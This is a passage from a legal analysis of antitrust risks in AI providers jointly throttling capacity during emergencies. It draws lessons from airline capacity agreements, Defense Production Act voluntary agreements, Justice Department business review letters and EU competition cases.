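| Kona | +3.5% | +26.4% | +4.8% | 75% |
| Lihue | −0.1% | +22.8% | +6.4% | 80% |
| All US airports | +1.8% | +1.7% | −4.1% | n/a |

Fares jumped in Hawaii in a year when they barely changed elsewhere and were flat or falling in other vacation cities, such as Orlando and Las Vegas. The index also includes flights from Hawaii to the mainland and abroad, which the agreement did not cover, so it probably understates the rise in interisland fares. The measured rise was smallest at Honolulu, where interisland flights made up less than half of boardings, and largest at Kona and Lihue, where they made up most. One would expect this pattern if the agreement was responsible.

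The comparison cannot show how much of the increase the agreement caused. Both airlines had been losing money and might have raised fares anyway, and Hawaiian filed for bankruptcy in March 2003. But interisland traffic fell by 9% that year, and weak demand usually pushes fares down. Blair and colleagues accept that some cuts and fare increases would probably have happened anyway, but conclude that the agreement was the main cause.

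Kamita (2010), in *Analyzing the Effects of Temporary Antitrust Immunity*, used fares from the interisland routes themselves, which avoids mixing in overseas tickets. An earlier draft put the capacity cut during the immunity at about 18%, on top of the cuts each airline had already made. Kamita found that fares rose during the immunity and stayed high until a new competitor arrived, more than two years after the immunity expired.

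This second finding matters more for AI. From October 2003, Aloha and Hawaiian no longer had immunity or an agreement, but fares did not return to their old level. Each airline had spent a year learning how the other would behave, and both could see that higher fares could be sustained. If they were only observing and responding to each other, that was lawful conscious parallelism, and antitrust enforcers had no obvious way to reverse the effect.

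The airlines also stopped selling discounted coupons that were good for a seat on any interisland flight. Residents had bought them for more than 30 years, and Hawaii's largest bank sold them from its cash machines. Hawaiian stopped selling the coupons in January 2003, and Aloha followed a day later. Apart from an anniversary promotion, they did not come back. An AI provider might similarly suspend its unlimited plan during a throttle, see its rivals do the same, and then face no competitive pressure to restore it.

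Fares fell when Mesa Air, a Phoenix airline, began interisland flights in June 2006 under the name go!. It advertised one-way tickets for $39 and cut the price to $19 just before its first flight. Hawaiian matched the $19 fare, and Aloha gave away 1,000 round trips. In 2007, Blair and colleagues called this a happy ending for consumers. But Aloha stopped carrying passengers in 2008, so the immunity had not preserved two airlines for long either.

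A two-day throttle would give AI providers much less time to learn from one another than Aloha and Hawaiian had. Customers may also have more alternatives, including models they can run on their own machines. But if providers throttled briefly during every heat wave, they could learn a good deal about how their rivals respond to scarcity. The Hawaiian case shows that a ban on discussing prices is weak protection when companies are allowed to agree on quantity.

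### Meetings run by the aviation administrator

Congress chose a more cautious procedure in 2003 for airports where airlines schedule more flights than the runways can handle. Section 41722 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Delay reduction actions*, lets the Secretary of Transportation ask airlines to meet the administrator of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to discuss cutting flights at peak hours. The administrator must first determine that a meeting is necessary, and the Secretary must find that it would meet a serious transportation need or achieve an important public benefit. The wording of the Secretary's test closely follows the Civil Aeronautics Board's old one.

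The FAA administrator chairs the meeting. Any scheduled airline may attend, so the largest ones cannot agree on cuts among themselves, and the discussion must stay within the airports and hours the administrator has named. Under the bargaining rules reproduced in FindLaw's *Delay reduction actions*, the administrator sets the targets for flight reductions and gives them to the airlines at least 48 hours before the meeting. An airline must make any offer to the administrator "rather than to another carrier", and the FAA must publish a transcript within three business days.

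The section contains no antitrust exemption. It is designed to keep the airlines from making an agreement that would need one. The government decides how large the total cut should be, and each airline decides what it is willing to give up. The weak point is that airlines at the same meeting can hear one another. If one said it would drop ten flights provided United did the same, the administrator would become a go-between, as in *Interstate Circuit*. The public transcript should discourage such remarks by making them easy to find.

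The FAA used the procedure at Chicago's O'Hare airport in August 2004. American and United, the two largest airlines there, had already trimmed their peak schedules that year at the government's request, but other airlines had undone the cuts by adding flights, and delays remained severe. After the meeting, the FAA issued an order that limited scheduled arrivals to 88 an hour for most of the day from November 1. The order bound the airlines that had added flights. If only two AI providers throttled their services, other providers could undo the cuts in the same way, and much faster, because a customer can redirect requests to another provider in seconds.

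In May 2025 the FAA called airlines to a meeting about Newark, where equipment failures, a shortage of air traffic controllers and runway repairs had caused long delays. It then capped the airport at 28 arrivals and 28 departures an hour during the main runway work, and at 34 of each afterwards. That September it raised the cap slightly and extended it to October 2026. Early in 2026 it turned to O'Hare again, because American and United were planning to add flights for the summer.

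At O'Hare in 2004 and at Newark, the meeting led to a binding order, which protects the airlines better than promises would. The airlines also have an incentive to make reasonable offers, because the FAA can impose a cap if the offers fall short.

### The November 2025 flight order

Later in 2025 the FAA ordered flight cuts across the country without using that procedure. Air traffic controllers were working without pay during that fall's government shutdown, and staffing problems were growing. The FAA's *Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations on the Use of Navigable Airspace* (2025) required airlines to reduce their domestic flights at 40 busy airports between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. According to the FAA, the cuts began at 4% on November 7 and were due to reach 10% a week later. The order took effect five days before the Federal Register published it.

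The FAA never imposed the full 10% cut. It froze the cuts at 6% on November 12 and lowered them to 3% from November 15, and FAA (2025) announced that the order would end at 6 a.m. on November 17. The FAA's *Cancellation of Emergency Order* explains that the agency stopped short of 10% because its data showed staffing moving back toward normal. The agency had tied the cuts to a measure of the danger and lifted them when that measure improved, and an AI throttle should work the same way.

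An airline could comply without any information about its rivals by applying the required percentage cut to its own schedule and choosing which flights to cancel. That put the airlines in the same position as the landlords in *Fisher*, but two airlines that agreed which cities each would abandon would have lost the antitrust protection that came with it.

The government also handled enforcement. On November 14, the FAA announced that it had identified airlines whose cuts were too small and might take action against them (*November 14 Addendum*, 2025). The penalty could be as much as $75,000 for each excess flight, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Reduces Airport Flight Cuts from 10% to 6% for Safety* (2025). Because the government collected the data and threatened the penalties, the airlines did not need to monitor one another, and such monitoring helps plaintiffs prove a cartel.

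A uniform percentage cut treats all flights alike, although canceling one of twelve daily flights to a large city does less harm than canceling the only flight to a small one. Airlines that choose their cuts separately may also all drop the same small city, as the Civil Aeronautics Board feared in 1973. The FAA could correct that by changing its order, without asking the airlines to negotiate.

### Adapting these procedures to AI

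An official could adapt the airport meetings to a throttle fairly directly. Before a heat wave, for example, the grid operator would work out how many megawatts data centers in the region needed to give up. The official would send that target to every large provider and ask each for a separate, confidential offer. A provider with a lot of work that could wait until night might offer more than its share, and one that served mainly hospitals might offer less. The official would then issue orders based on the offers.

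Confidential offers would improve on the airline procedure. Flight schedules are public, so an airline reveals little by offering to drop the 5 p.m. flight to Denver, but an AI provider's offer could show its rivals how much spare capacity it has. The official could publish the total cut at once and the individual offers some months later. Delaying publication would also make sense during a cyberattack, when the attackers might learn from a transcript which services were about to change.

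The 48 hours' notice would suit a heat wave but would be too long for an attack already under way. An order like the one of November 2025 works better in an attack, provided officials have chosen the baseline in advance. Measuring cuts from last year's output would be harsh on a provider that had doubled in size since then, and would protect the market shares of its slower-growing rivals. A recent baseline, such as average use over the previous four weeks, would be fairer.

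The harder problem is that no agency has powers over AI service comparable to those behind the FAA's November order, which relied on the agency's legal powers over the use of airspace and its power to act in emergencies. Powers over electricity may fill part of the gap. A 2025 Texas law provides for large new data centers to reduce their use of grid power in an emergency, but it would not help against an attack that left the grid untouched. Without power to issue an order, the official could collect offers but not compel cuts, and the providers would need an exemption or some other statutory protection, such as the defense available for voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act.

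Whoever ran the throttle should copy the 1971 condition on spare planes. Braniff, a smaller airline, raised a similar concern in 1973. It feared that American, TWA and United would use the fuel they saved on the agreed routes to compete harder on Braniff's routes. AI providers could likewise move freed chips to training or to customers outside the throttle, so an order issued during a cyberattack would have to specify how they may use those chips.

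The payments between the Hawaiian airlines are the feature most worth avoiding. An AI provider that had to compensate its rivals for every customer it gained would stop trying to gain any. The payments may still look fair, because they would compensate a provider that throttles honestly when it loses customers to one that does not. Blair and colleagues argue that if the public wanted to keep both Hawaiian airlines in business, it should have given them money instead of antitrust immunity. The federal government had already given airlines $5 billion in grants after the 2001 attacks. A government could pay each AI provider for the capacity it gives up, as grid operators already pay some factories to use less power at peak times. A provider paid under its own separate contract would have less need for a promise from its rivals.

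Finally, the official should record each provider's prices, discounts and usage limits before the throttle and compare them with what customers get afterwards. In Hawaii, the Department of Transportation asked for three months of earlier fares but required reporting only during the period of immunity. To detect a lasting price increase like the one Kamita found, the official would have to keep collecting data for a year or two after normal service resumed. The official could not order prices back down without a separate legal power, but competitors considering entering the market could at least see where prices had stayed high.

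## Defense and disaster agreements in the United States

The airlines relied on statutes written for their own industry, but almost any industry can use section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed to mobilize industry for the Korean War. Section 708 lets competitors make a voluntary agreement that the federal government sponsors and supervises, and they may rely on that agreement as a defense in antitrust suits. Presidents have used the procedure mostly to increase the supply of goods such as medical supplies or nuclear fuel, whereas a throttle would reduce AI capacity.

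### How an agreement takes effect

Under section 4558 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, the President must first find conditions that "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". The threat need only be possible, so the President can act before anything has gone wrong. The President may then consult companies about an agreement or delegate this to a Senate-confirmed official, who becomes the sponsor. A 2012 executive order divides this power among departments by subject. The Secretary of Energy would be the natural sponsor of a throttle to protect the grid. The Secretary of Commerce, who is responsible for services that no other department covers, could sponsor one against a cyberattack.

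The sponsor must consult the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before approaching any company, and needs the Attorney General's approval to do so. The government must also have rules for developing and carrying out agreements. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has had such rules since 1981, so a sponsor would have existing rules to work from.

The companies draft the agreement at meetings chaired by the sponsor and attended by the Attorney General and the FTC chairman, or their delegates. The government announces each meeting at least seven days ahead. The public may attend unless the sponsor finds that the discussion will involve protected matters such as classified information or trade secrets, and each meeting must have a verbatim transcript. The aviation administrator's schedule reduction meetings have similar safeguards, but each airline may make offers only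 to the administrator, whereas section 708 allows competitors to bargain with one another.

The agreement takes effect only after the sponsor certifies that it is necessary and sends a copy to Congress. The Attorney General must also publish a written finding that the agreement's purpose "may not reasonably be achieved" through a less anticompetitive agreement, or without any agreement. The Civil Aeronautics Board did not have to meet such a test when it approved the airlines' capacity cuts in the 1970s.

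A federal employee must attend every meeting held to carry out the agreement. The companies must keep records and open them to the sponsor and the antitrust agencies. They must also be reasonably representative of their industry, which would make it hard for the two largest AI providers to set up an agreement by themselves. The sponsor or the Attorney General can change or end the agreement at any time, and the companies then immediately lose protection for anything they do outside the new terms. The agreement expires after five years unless officials repeat the certification and the finding.

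### What the defense covers

A company with a valid agreement can still be sued. To use the agreement as a defense, the company must prove that the President or a delegate initiated the agreement, that the company followed the statute, the rules and the agreement's terms, and that its conduct fell within the approved scope. The defense applies in civil and criminal antitrust cases, including those under state law, so state attorneys general could not avoid it.

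Section 708 requires the government to initiate the agreement, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could not use it to protect the weeks of contacts that the *Buist* plaintiffs cite, which took place before any official had started the process. Companies may ask an official to start the process, and the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine protects that request. They would be wise not to discuss percentages with one another until the official has convened them.

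The defense also fails unless the government "authorized and actively supervised" the agreement, a condition much like the second part of the *Midcal* test for state programs. In Hawaii, the two airlines kept their immunity even though the Department of Transportation failed to monitor them. Under section 708, a similar failure could leave companies without a defense for conduct they had thought was safe. AI providers would want a named official to review each cut and record the decision.

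A plaintiff can defeat the defense by showing that a company acted "for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws". Before Congress amended the section in 1991, the company had to prove good faith, so the current wording favors defendants. The defense would not help providers that used a throttle to agree to end discounts, because an approved plan for cutting capacity would not cover an agreement on prices.

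Section 708 also protects companies against some contract claims, which the airline approvals did not clearly do. A company has a defense if it broke a contract predominantly because of emergency action it took to carry out an approved agreement. A business that had paid for guaranteed computing capacity might therefore be unable to recover losses caused by a throttle, although the provider would still have to limit those losses as far as possible.

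### Orders under section 707

Under Section 707, nobody is liable for "damages or penalties" for an act that results from complying with a rule, regulation or order under the Act, even if a court later finds it invalid. A provider that cut service to comply with such an order would therefore not have to compensate its customers if the order were struck down.

But this protection may not extend to antitrust claims. Section 708 provides that nothing else in the Act creates an antitrust immunity or defense. Read literally, section 708 prevents a provider from using section 707 as a defense to an antitrust claim. If customers accused a provider of joining a cartel, it would do better to rely on *Fisher v. City of Berkeley*, the rent-control case. Section 707 would help more against claims for breach of contract.

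The President probably could not use the Act to order a throttle either. Title I lets the President put defense contracts ahead of other work and allocate scarce resources. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the President must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without appreciable hardship in the civilian market. Electricity could meet that test during a grid emergency, and an order allocating it would force data centers to do less. AI service during a cyberattack fits the test poorly, because the problem would be that attackers could get too much of it.

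### An Act that keeps expiring

In early December 2026 the Act was in force, but most of it was due to expire on December 11. Section 2004 of a stopgap spending bill (Congressional Record, 2026), which the President signed on September 2, had moved the expiry date from September 30. Senate leaders were preparing to combine another stopgap with the annual defense bill, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). That package could also extend the Act, as the previous defense bill did in December 2025. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950. The most recent lapse was in October and November 2025.

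Sections 707 and 708 have no expiry date, as the U.S. Code's *Termination of Chapter* shows, but the Act's definitions and the President's power to issue orders under Title I do expire. During a lapse, officials could still sponsor an agreement to help provide for the "national defense", but the Act would no longer define the phrase. A plaintiff could then argue that the phrase had its ordinary, mainly military meaning.

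The current definition of national defense in the U.S. Code is much broader, and includes energy production, homeland security, and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". Critical infrastructure can be "physical or cyber-based", as long as damage to it would have a debilitating effect on national security, which includes the economy and public health. The collapse of a power grid would clearly qualify, as would a nationwide attack on hospital networks. A general slowdown in AI development would be harder to fit under this definition, though a sympathetic President could argue for it by citing Amodei's fear that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet.

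Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticizes this "ever-expanding" definition for letting presidents of both parties subsidize favored industries. Congress may expand the definition further. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would add public health emergencies to it and extend the Act to September 2031.

### FEMA's pandemic agreement

During the COVID-19 pandemic, FEMA sponsored a voluntary agreement on making and distributing protective equipment, drugs, ventilators and other medical supplies. This tested how quickly the government could set up such an agreement in an emergency.

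| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since the first step |
|---|---|---|
| March 27 | The President delegates the power to sponsor agreements on COVID-19 | 0 |
| May 12 | FEMA announces a public meeting on a proposed agreement | 46 |
| May 21 | FEMA holds the meeting | 55 |
| August 17 | The agreement takes effect | 143 |
| December 7 | FEMA publishes the first plan for using it, on protective equipment | 255 |

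Although FEMA already had its procedural rules and strong reasons to hurry, it took almost five months to put the agreement in place and more than eight to publish a plan of action, section 708's term for a documented method of carrying out an agreement. Plans for other products, including drugs, diagnostic tests and medical gases, followed in 2021. A two-day AI emergency would end long before officials could arrange the first public meeting.

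Under the agreement, manufacturers and distributors could work with FEMA on where supplies should go and share information that competitors normally keep from one another. Some customers might receive less as a result, such as dentists if gloves went to hospitals treating COVID-19 patients instead. An AI throttle that put hospitals ahead of students would involve the same kind of choice. But FEMA wanted factories to make as many gloves as they could, while a throttle would reduce the total supply of AI services.

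FEMA acknowledged that it may not have had enough properly trained staff to manage its use of the Act during the pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service. This matters to companies because their antitrust defense depends on active supervision. A department sponsoring an AI throttle would need, at short notice, people who could tell from a provider's usage data whether the provider had cut what it promised.

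### Nuclear fuel and shared oil

The Energy Department has used section 708 without a sudden crisis. American nuclear power plants had been buying roughly a quarter of their uranium enrichment from Russia, and in May 2025 an executive order told the Secretary of Energy to seek voluntary agreements with nuclear companies. In August the department announced a consortium covering the fuel supply chain, from processing uranium ore to recycling spent fuel. It scheduled the first meeting for October 14, nearly five months after the order. Section 708 was still in force then, although most of the Act had lapsed.

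One aim was to let companies buy enriched uranium together. Joint buying can raise antitrust concerns because buyers who combine can force suppliers to accept low prices, but the government hoped that larger and more certain orders would encourage suppliers to build new plants. The consortium is a useful precedent for preparing early, but not for cutting output.

The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 gives oil companies a separate antitrust defense when they help carry out the emergency program of the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries founded after the 1973 embargo. In a severe shortage, the program can require member countries to reduce consumption and share the remaining oil. Companies may then exchange information about stocks and shipments and redirect cargoes under government supervision. This is closer to an agreed capacity cut than the nuclear consortium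 is, because the companies are dividing a reduced supply. But they did not choose to reduce it, and the promise to cut consumption comes from the member governments.

### Answers within seven days

During the pandemic, companies that could not wait for a voluntary agreement could get a faster answer by asking the Justice Department or the FTC to review their proposals. Such reviews often take months, but on March 24, 2020, the agencies promised to answer proposals concerning COVID-19 and public health within seven days of receiving the necessary information. The Justice Department answers in a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement.

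On April 4 the department issued a favorable letter to five medical distributors that wanted to work with FEMA and other agencies to get supplies to hospitals. FEMA's formal agreement took effect more than four months later, so the letter was more useful to companies trying to deliver masks in April.

It also gave them much less protection. The department can change its mind, although according to its regulations it has never brought criminal charges over conduct it had cleared after full disclosure. Customers and state attorneys general can still sue. Project Glasswing is Anthropic's program for giving selected companies early access to a powerful model so they can fix security flaws. In a ProMarket commentary on the program, Singh recommends that the participants seek a business review letter, arguing that it makes government action much less likely and can set limits on what the companies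 share.

### The letter on culling hogs

One of the 2020 letters concerned a reduction. That spring, COVID-19 outbreaks among workers closed or slowed many American pork plants, and at the worst point the plants slaughtered over a third fewer hogs than usual. Farmers could not wait for the plants to recover, because a hog near market weight gains about two pounds a day and can soon become too large for a plant's equipment, while younger animals need its space in the barn. Some farmers had to kill healthy hogs they could not sell.

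The National Pork Producers Council, a trade association, wanted to help farmers kill hogs humanely and dispose of the carcasses safely. It proposed sharing information and good practices and working with the U.S. Department of Agriculture and state officials. On May 15, 2020, the Justice Department replied that it did not presently intend to challenge the plan.

The egg buyers had treated advice to slaughter hens early as evidence of a cartel, whereas the department accepted advice on killing hogs. The two cases differ in what limited the supply of food. The buyers argued that a smaller flock meant fewer eggs. In the spring of 2020, closed plants limited the supply of pork, and hogs that no plant could slaughter would not have become food anyway.

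Suppose farmers have 100 hogs ready for market each day and the plants can take only 60. If the farmers kill the other 40, the supply of pork that day doesn't change. If they agree to kill 50, only 50 reach the plants and the price rises. Helping farmers kill surplus animals humanely is therefore very different from agreeing on how many to kill. The letter is good authority for providing that help but offers little support for such an agreement.

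Even the first cull could slightly harm competition. Farmers can slow a hog's growth by changing its feed, so some of the 40 might have survived until the plants reopened. Killing them could reduce the supply of pork a few weeks later. A large backlog also lets meatpackers pay less for each hog, and farmers who reduced it together would get a better price. Antitrust law protects the packers, as buyers, from such an agreement even if shoppers never notice it. These risks were a good reason to let each farmer decide how many animals to kill.

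The letter's reasoning applies fairly well to a failing power grid. If the grid can supply only 70% of the electricity that data centers normally use, the shortage limits AI service just as the closed plants limited the pork supply. Providers could share advice on shutting down machines without losing customers' data, or on moving urgent work to other regions. The Justice Department could approve such an exchange without approving an agreement to cut capacity by 30%. A provider with its own generators could keep serving customers, much as a farmer who found an open plant could still sell hogs.

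Agreements that respond to lost capacity are a poor model for a cyberattack, in which AI providers' machines would still have power and customers would still want the service. Output would fall only because the providers chose to reduce it. They could still share information on how to recognize attackers' requests, but an agreement to serve fewer requests overall would not be a response to lost capacity.

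### Antibody makers and capacity data

In July 2020 the Justice Department cleared six drug companies, including Eli Lilly, Amgen and AstraZeneca, to exchange information. They were developing or preparing to manufacture antibody treatments for COVID-19 and did not know which would work. If one treatment succeeded, its developer might need more factory space than it had, while a competitor whose treatment had failed might have space to spare. The companies proposed to share information about production capacity, raw materials and supplies so that they could expand output quickly. They promised not to share treatment prices or production costs.

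AI providers would need similar data to carry out an agreed capacity cut. The letter suggests that the department can accept an exchange of capacity data among competitors in an emergency if it is limited to what the task requires and excludes prices. But the drug companies could argue that each exchange might lead to more medicine being produced. AI providers would use the data to limit what they sold, so they could not assume that the department would accept their exchange too.

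### Whether section 708 covers an agreed cut

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is now worded broadly enough to cover an agreed capacity cut. Until 2009, voluntary agreements had to serve defense through preparedness programs and "the expansion of productive capacity and supply". Congress replaced that language with a general reference to national defense, which by then included protecting critical infrastructure. The section's heading still mentions expanding supply, but courts use headings mainly to resolve doubts about the text below them. The Act's opening findings, as compiled in govinfo's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, also call for protecting critical infrastructure "under emergency conditions".

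One early agreement under section 708 restricted output, in this case lending. In 1951, the government worried that heavy borrowing was driving up prices during the Korean War. Banks, insurers and other lenders joined a voluntary program to hold back loans that did not serve defense or other essential needs. Committees of lenders advised on doubtful cases, but each lender made its own final decision.

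In 1952 Congress barred new approvals of voluntary credit agreements under the Act after June 30 of that year, and in 1969 it removed the bar. This history gives AI providers some support, because Congress would not have needed to prohibit agreements that section 708 could never have covered. It is not conclusive, because Congress has since rewritten the section several times. The 1951 program also gave each lender more discretion than a fixed 30% cut would give each provider.

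A plaintiff would answer that courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly. Congress has let farmers process and market their crops together since 1922, but in 2011 a federal judge in Idaho refused to dismiss a case against potato growers who had allegedly agreed to plant less. The judge reasoned that permission to sell together did not include permission to limit planting. Section 708 is not restricted to particular activities in this way, but a sponsor should still ensure that the agreement states expressly that companies will reduce service, by how much, and for how long. Referring only to "coordinating capacity" would risk the same dispute.

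The Attorney General's finding could be a greater obstacle than the wording. In a grid emergency, the grid operator may be able to limit each data center's power directly, which would make an agreement among providers unnecessary. If not, the government might still pay each provider separately to use less power. An agreement would be easier to justify in a cyberattack that moved from one company's models to another's, because no federal agency has a ready-made power to ration AI service and one provider's cut would accomplish little if the attackers could send their requests to another.

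### Preparing an agreement before an emergency

Section 708 would be most useful if the government and the providers completed the slow steps in advance. The President need only find that conditions may pose a threat, and an approved agreement lasts for five years. Shipping companies have had an agreement since 1997 to provide vessels to the military in stages during a crisis. AI providers could likewise agree in principle to a throttle and approve detailed plans for a blackout and for a cyberattack, which would go unused until an official activated them.

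Each plan would have to specify in advance who can start the throttle, how to calculate each provider's normal output, which customers keep full service, how providers may use the freed chips, and what ends the cut. Otherwise, the providers would have to decide these terms together during the attack, with no time to negotiate, and some of their decisions might fall outside the approved scope.

The meeting rules allow a prepared plan to start quickly. Officials normally announce a meeting in advance, but if they have closed it to protect secrets, they may publish the notice up to ten days afterwards. The companies must still notify the sponsor and the antitrust agencies beforehand, and the sponsor must notify Congress. An official could therefore convene the providers by telephone within hours, with a federal employee on the call, without first publishing a notice that might alert the attackers.

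Section 708 has a faster procedure for unplanned emergencies. If an event "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure", the President can personally determine that a specific agreement is necessary. The sponsor can then skip the ten-day consultation, and the required notices can follow as soon as practicable. But the agreement still needs the Attorney General's finding, and the procedure applies only after an event has done some damage, so it would not help providers that wanted to prevent a blackout.

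Even a well-prepared agreement would be voluntary, so a provider could refuse to join and take customers from those that did. The plan would therefore work best if the government could also issue orders to providers that stayed out. The procedure also depends on an administration that wants to sponsor it. The Trump administration scorned the AI companies' request for a broad exemption, but it might view an agreement limited to two-day emergencies more favorably, since federal officials would decide when to use it and could cancel it at any time.

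## Crisis output cuts in European and British law

Section 708 can protect AI providers only from claims under American law. They also sell their models in Europe, often running them on machines in the United States, so a capacity cut agreed in Washington could slow service for a law firm in Frankfurt. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, can punish an agreement made abroad if its immediate and substantial effects in Europe were foreseeable.

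The EU's highest court confirmed this on February 26, 2026, in 13 judgments on a cargo airline cartel, which the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly case law digest* (2026) summarizes. The airlines had coordinated fuel and security surcharges. In 2017 the Commission fined 19 airlines a total of €776 million, according to Macfarlanes' *Final boarding call*. The airlines argued that the Commission had no power over freight flown into Europe, because they had sold almost all of it elsewhere. The Court disagreed, since the cartel would foreseeably make that freight more expensive.

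AI providers could argue that two days of reduced service would have no substantial effect. That is plausible if the cuts spare most European customers, but much less so if every leading provider reduces service worldwide by 30%.

### The European ban and its exemption

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between businesses that have as their "object or effect" the restriction of competition, and it lists limits on production as an example. A prohibited agreement is void, and the Commission can fine each company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Customers can sue for their losses in national courts but cannot recover triple damages.

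An agreement restricts competition "by object" if it is so harmful by nature that nobody needs to prove its effects. In *European Superleague Company* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union named limits on production capacity among the clearest examples, alongside price fixing and dividing up customers. The court added that companies can break the rule even if they do not intend to restrict competition or are pursuing a legitimate aim.

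So far this resembles the American per se rule, but Article 101(3) gives companies a second chance. Even an agreement that restricts competition by object is lawful if the companies prove that it:

- improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress;
- gives consumers a fair share of the benefit;
- imposes no restriction that those aims do not require;
- does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

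Engineers' testimony that a throttle had averted a blackout would be central to the defense in Europe, though it would not matter under the per se rule.

The benefits must be large enough to make up for the harm to competition. Suppose a 30% cut in AI service lasting two days is certain to prevent a blackout. Counting only lost service, customers lose 0.6 days to the cut. If there was a 50% chance of a blackout that would have stopped the service for one day, the cut saves them half a day on average, which is less than they lose. If the blackout would have lasted three days, the cut saves them 1.5 days on average. A real assessment would also have to consider prices and which customers lost service, but the providers would need such estimates, preferably written down before the cut.

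The benefits must also reach the customers harmed by the cut. The Court of Justice requires a positive effect on all users in the markets concerned, and a customer in Lisbon gains little if their service is cut to protect a power grid in Germany. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors, benefits to society count only if the people who benefit are substantially the same as the customers. A cut that protects hospitals from a cyberattack may not meet this test, because the hospitals may not buy AI services at all.

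The third condition resembles the Attorney General's finding under section 708, except that the providers themselves would have to prove that they needed an agreement. The last condition is easier to meet if the providers keep competing on price and for one another's customers during the throttle.

Until 2004, companies could notify the European Commission of an agreement and ask for an exemption. Now they must judge for themselves whether their agreements are legal, so providers in an emergency would have to act first and might learn only years later whether they had been right.

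### The Irish plan to close slaughterhouses

Ireland's beef processors, with considerable government encouragement, planned to cut capacity and tried to justify the cut by a crisis in their industry. The European Court of Justice's *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd* (2008) describes overcapacity of about 32% in the country's slaughterhouses, measured at peak throughput. In 1998 a study that the government and the industry had jointly requested recommended reducing the number of processors from 20 to between four and six, with the companies that stayed compensating those that left. The next year a task force appointed by the agriculture minister reached similar conclusions and proposed a compensation fund.

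The ten largest processors set up the Beef Industry Development Society (BIDS) in 2002 to carry this out. Enterprise Ireland, a state agency, helped with the negotiations, according to Farmers Weekly's *Irish meat processing industry faces cuts*. Its members supplied about 93% of the market and planned to retire about 25% of the industry's capacity, enough to slaughter 420,000 cattle a year.

The companies that left would shut their plants, keep the land out of beef processing for five years, and stay out of the Irish industry for two years. The others would pay for this through a levy of €2 on each animal up to their usual number and €11 on each animal above it. A company that went from its usual 50,000 cattle to 60,000 would pay €100,000 on the first 50,000 and €110,000 on the extra 10,000.

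BIDS argued that it was not limiting production, because the remaining companies could meet all the demand and each could still set its own prices and output. Ireland's High Court accepted in 2006 that the plan did not fall under the European ban, but found that it would not have qualified for an exemption. The Competition Authority appealed, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the European court whether the plan restricted competition by object.

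In November 2008 the European court ruled that the plan's object was to restrict competition. The plan let the companies become more profitable without competing harder or merging, which would otherwise have been their only options. The €11 levy discouraged successful companies from growing. The restrictions on closed plants kept out newcomers, who would have found it much cheaper to take over an old slaughterhouse than to build one. Even if the companies had wanted only to remedy a crisis, that motive could count only toward an exemption from the ban. The judges treated the time limits on the restrictions in the same way. They described the government's part in the plan but gave it no weight.

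The case then returned to the High Court, which had to decide whether the plan qualified for an exemption. The Commission submitted observations in 2010, which it had done in only three earlier national cases. In January 2011, before the High Court ruled, BIDS withdrew its claim and agreed to pay a substantial part of the authority's costs, according to *Beef Industry Development Society Investigation* (2011) from the CCPC, Ireland's competition agency. The plan remained unlawful, and seven and a half years had passed since the authority first went to court.

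A short AI throttle would do less lasting damage than the beef plan, because no provider would leave the market and no data center would close for good. But its defenders could not use BIDS's best argument, that total output would stay the same, because a throttle is meant to reduce output. A fine on providers that exceeded their caps would also work much like the €11 levy. When the judgment came out, the European Commission (2008) welcomed it as confirmation that agreements between competitors to restrict capacity or production are hardcore restrictions, its term for the most serious kind.

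### Public-interest rules after *Superleague*

European judges have sometimes accepted a public-interest argument that the US Supreme Court rejected in *Professional Engineers*. In *Wouters* (2002), the Dutch bar had forbidden lawyers to form partnerships with accountants. The Court of Justice agreed that the rule restricted competition, but held that it fell outside Article 101 because the bar could reasonably think it necessary for the proper practice of law. Accountants may have to report what they find, which could conflict with a lawyer's duty to stay independent and keep clients' secrets. In 2006 the Court took the same approach to Olympic doping rules.

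To use this argument, the companies must show that their agreement pursues a legitimate aim in the public interest, that the means are necessary, and that any harm to competition is no greater than it has to be. A throttle to counter an attack on hospitals might well meet these conditions. The providers would also not have to prove that their own customers had benefited.

*Superleague* probably rules out the *Wouters* argument here. The case concerned rules that let football's governing bodies, FIFA and UEFA, decide whether anyone else could start an international club competition. The Court held that the *Wouters* argument is not available for an agreement that restricts competition by object, however good its aim. Such an agreement needs an exemption under Article 101(3), which is harder to obtain. The Court regards limits on production capacity as a leading example of a restriction by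 object, so a pact to serve 30% fewer requests would almost certainly need an exemption too.

A case about Portuguese football clubs leaves slightly more room to defend agreements made in a crisis. In April 2020, with the season suspended, the clubs agreed not to hire any player who ended his contract because of COVID-19. In *CD Tondela and Others* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union said that such a no-poach pact would usually restrict competition by object, but that a judge must first examine its content, context and aims. If the pact was not harmful enough to count as a restriction by object, the clubs can still argue that it served the public interest, according to Macfarlanes' *How to justify a no-poach agreement*. The Court left the decision to the Portuguese judges.

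The clubs argued that keeping teams intact would allow the league to resume, and so restore competition on the pitch. AI providers could not make this argument, because they don't need one another to offer a service. The Court of Justice also said that judges may keep their study of the context to a minimum for the most harmful agreements, such as market sharing. Elsewhere in the judgment, it named capacity limits among the most harmful types of conduct.

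Providers might find it easier to defend a common standard for screening requests, as they might in an American court. A European judge could find that such a standard does not restrict competition by object, and then apply *Wouters*. Most of the cases in which the *Wouters* argument succeeded involved professional or sporting bodies, though the Court has not limited it to them.

### Milk, potatoes and flowers

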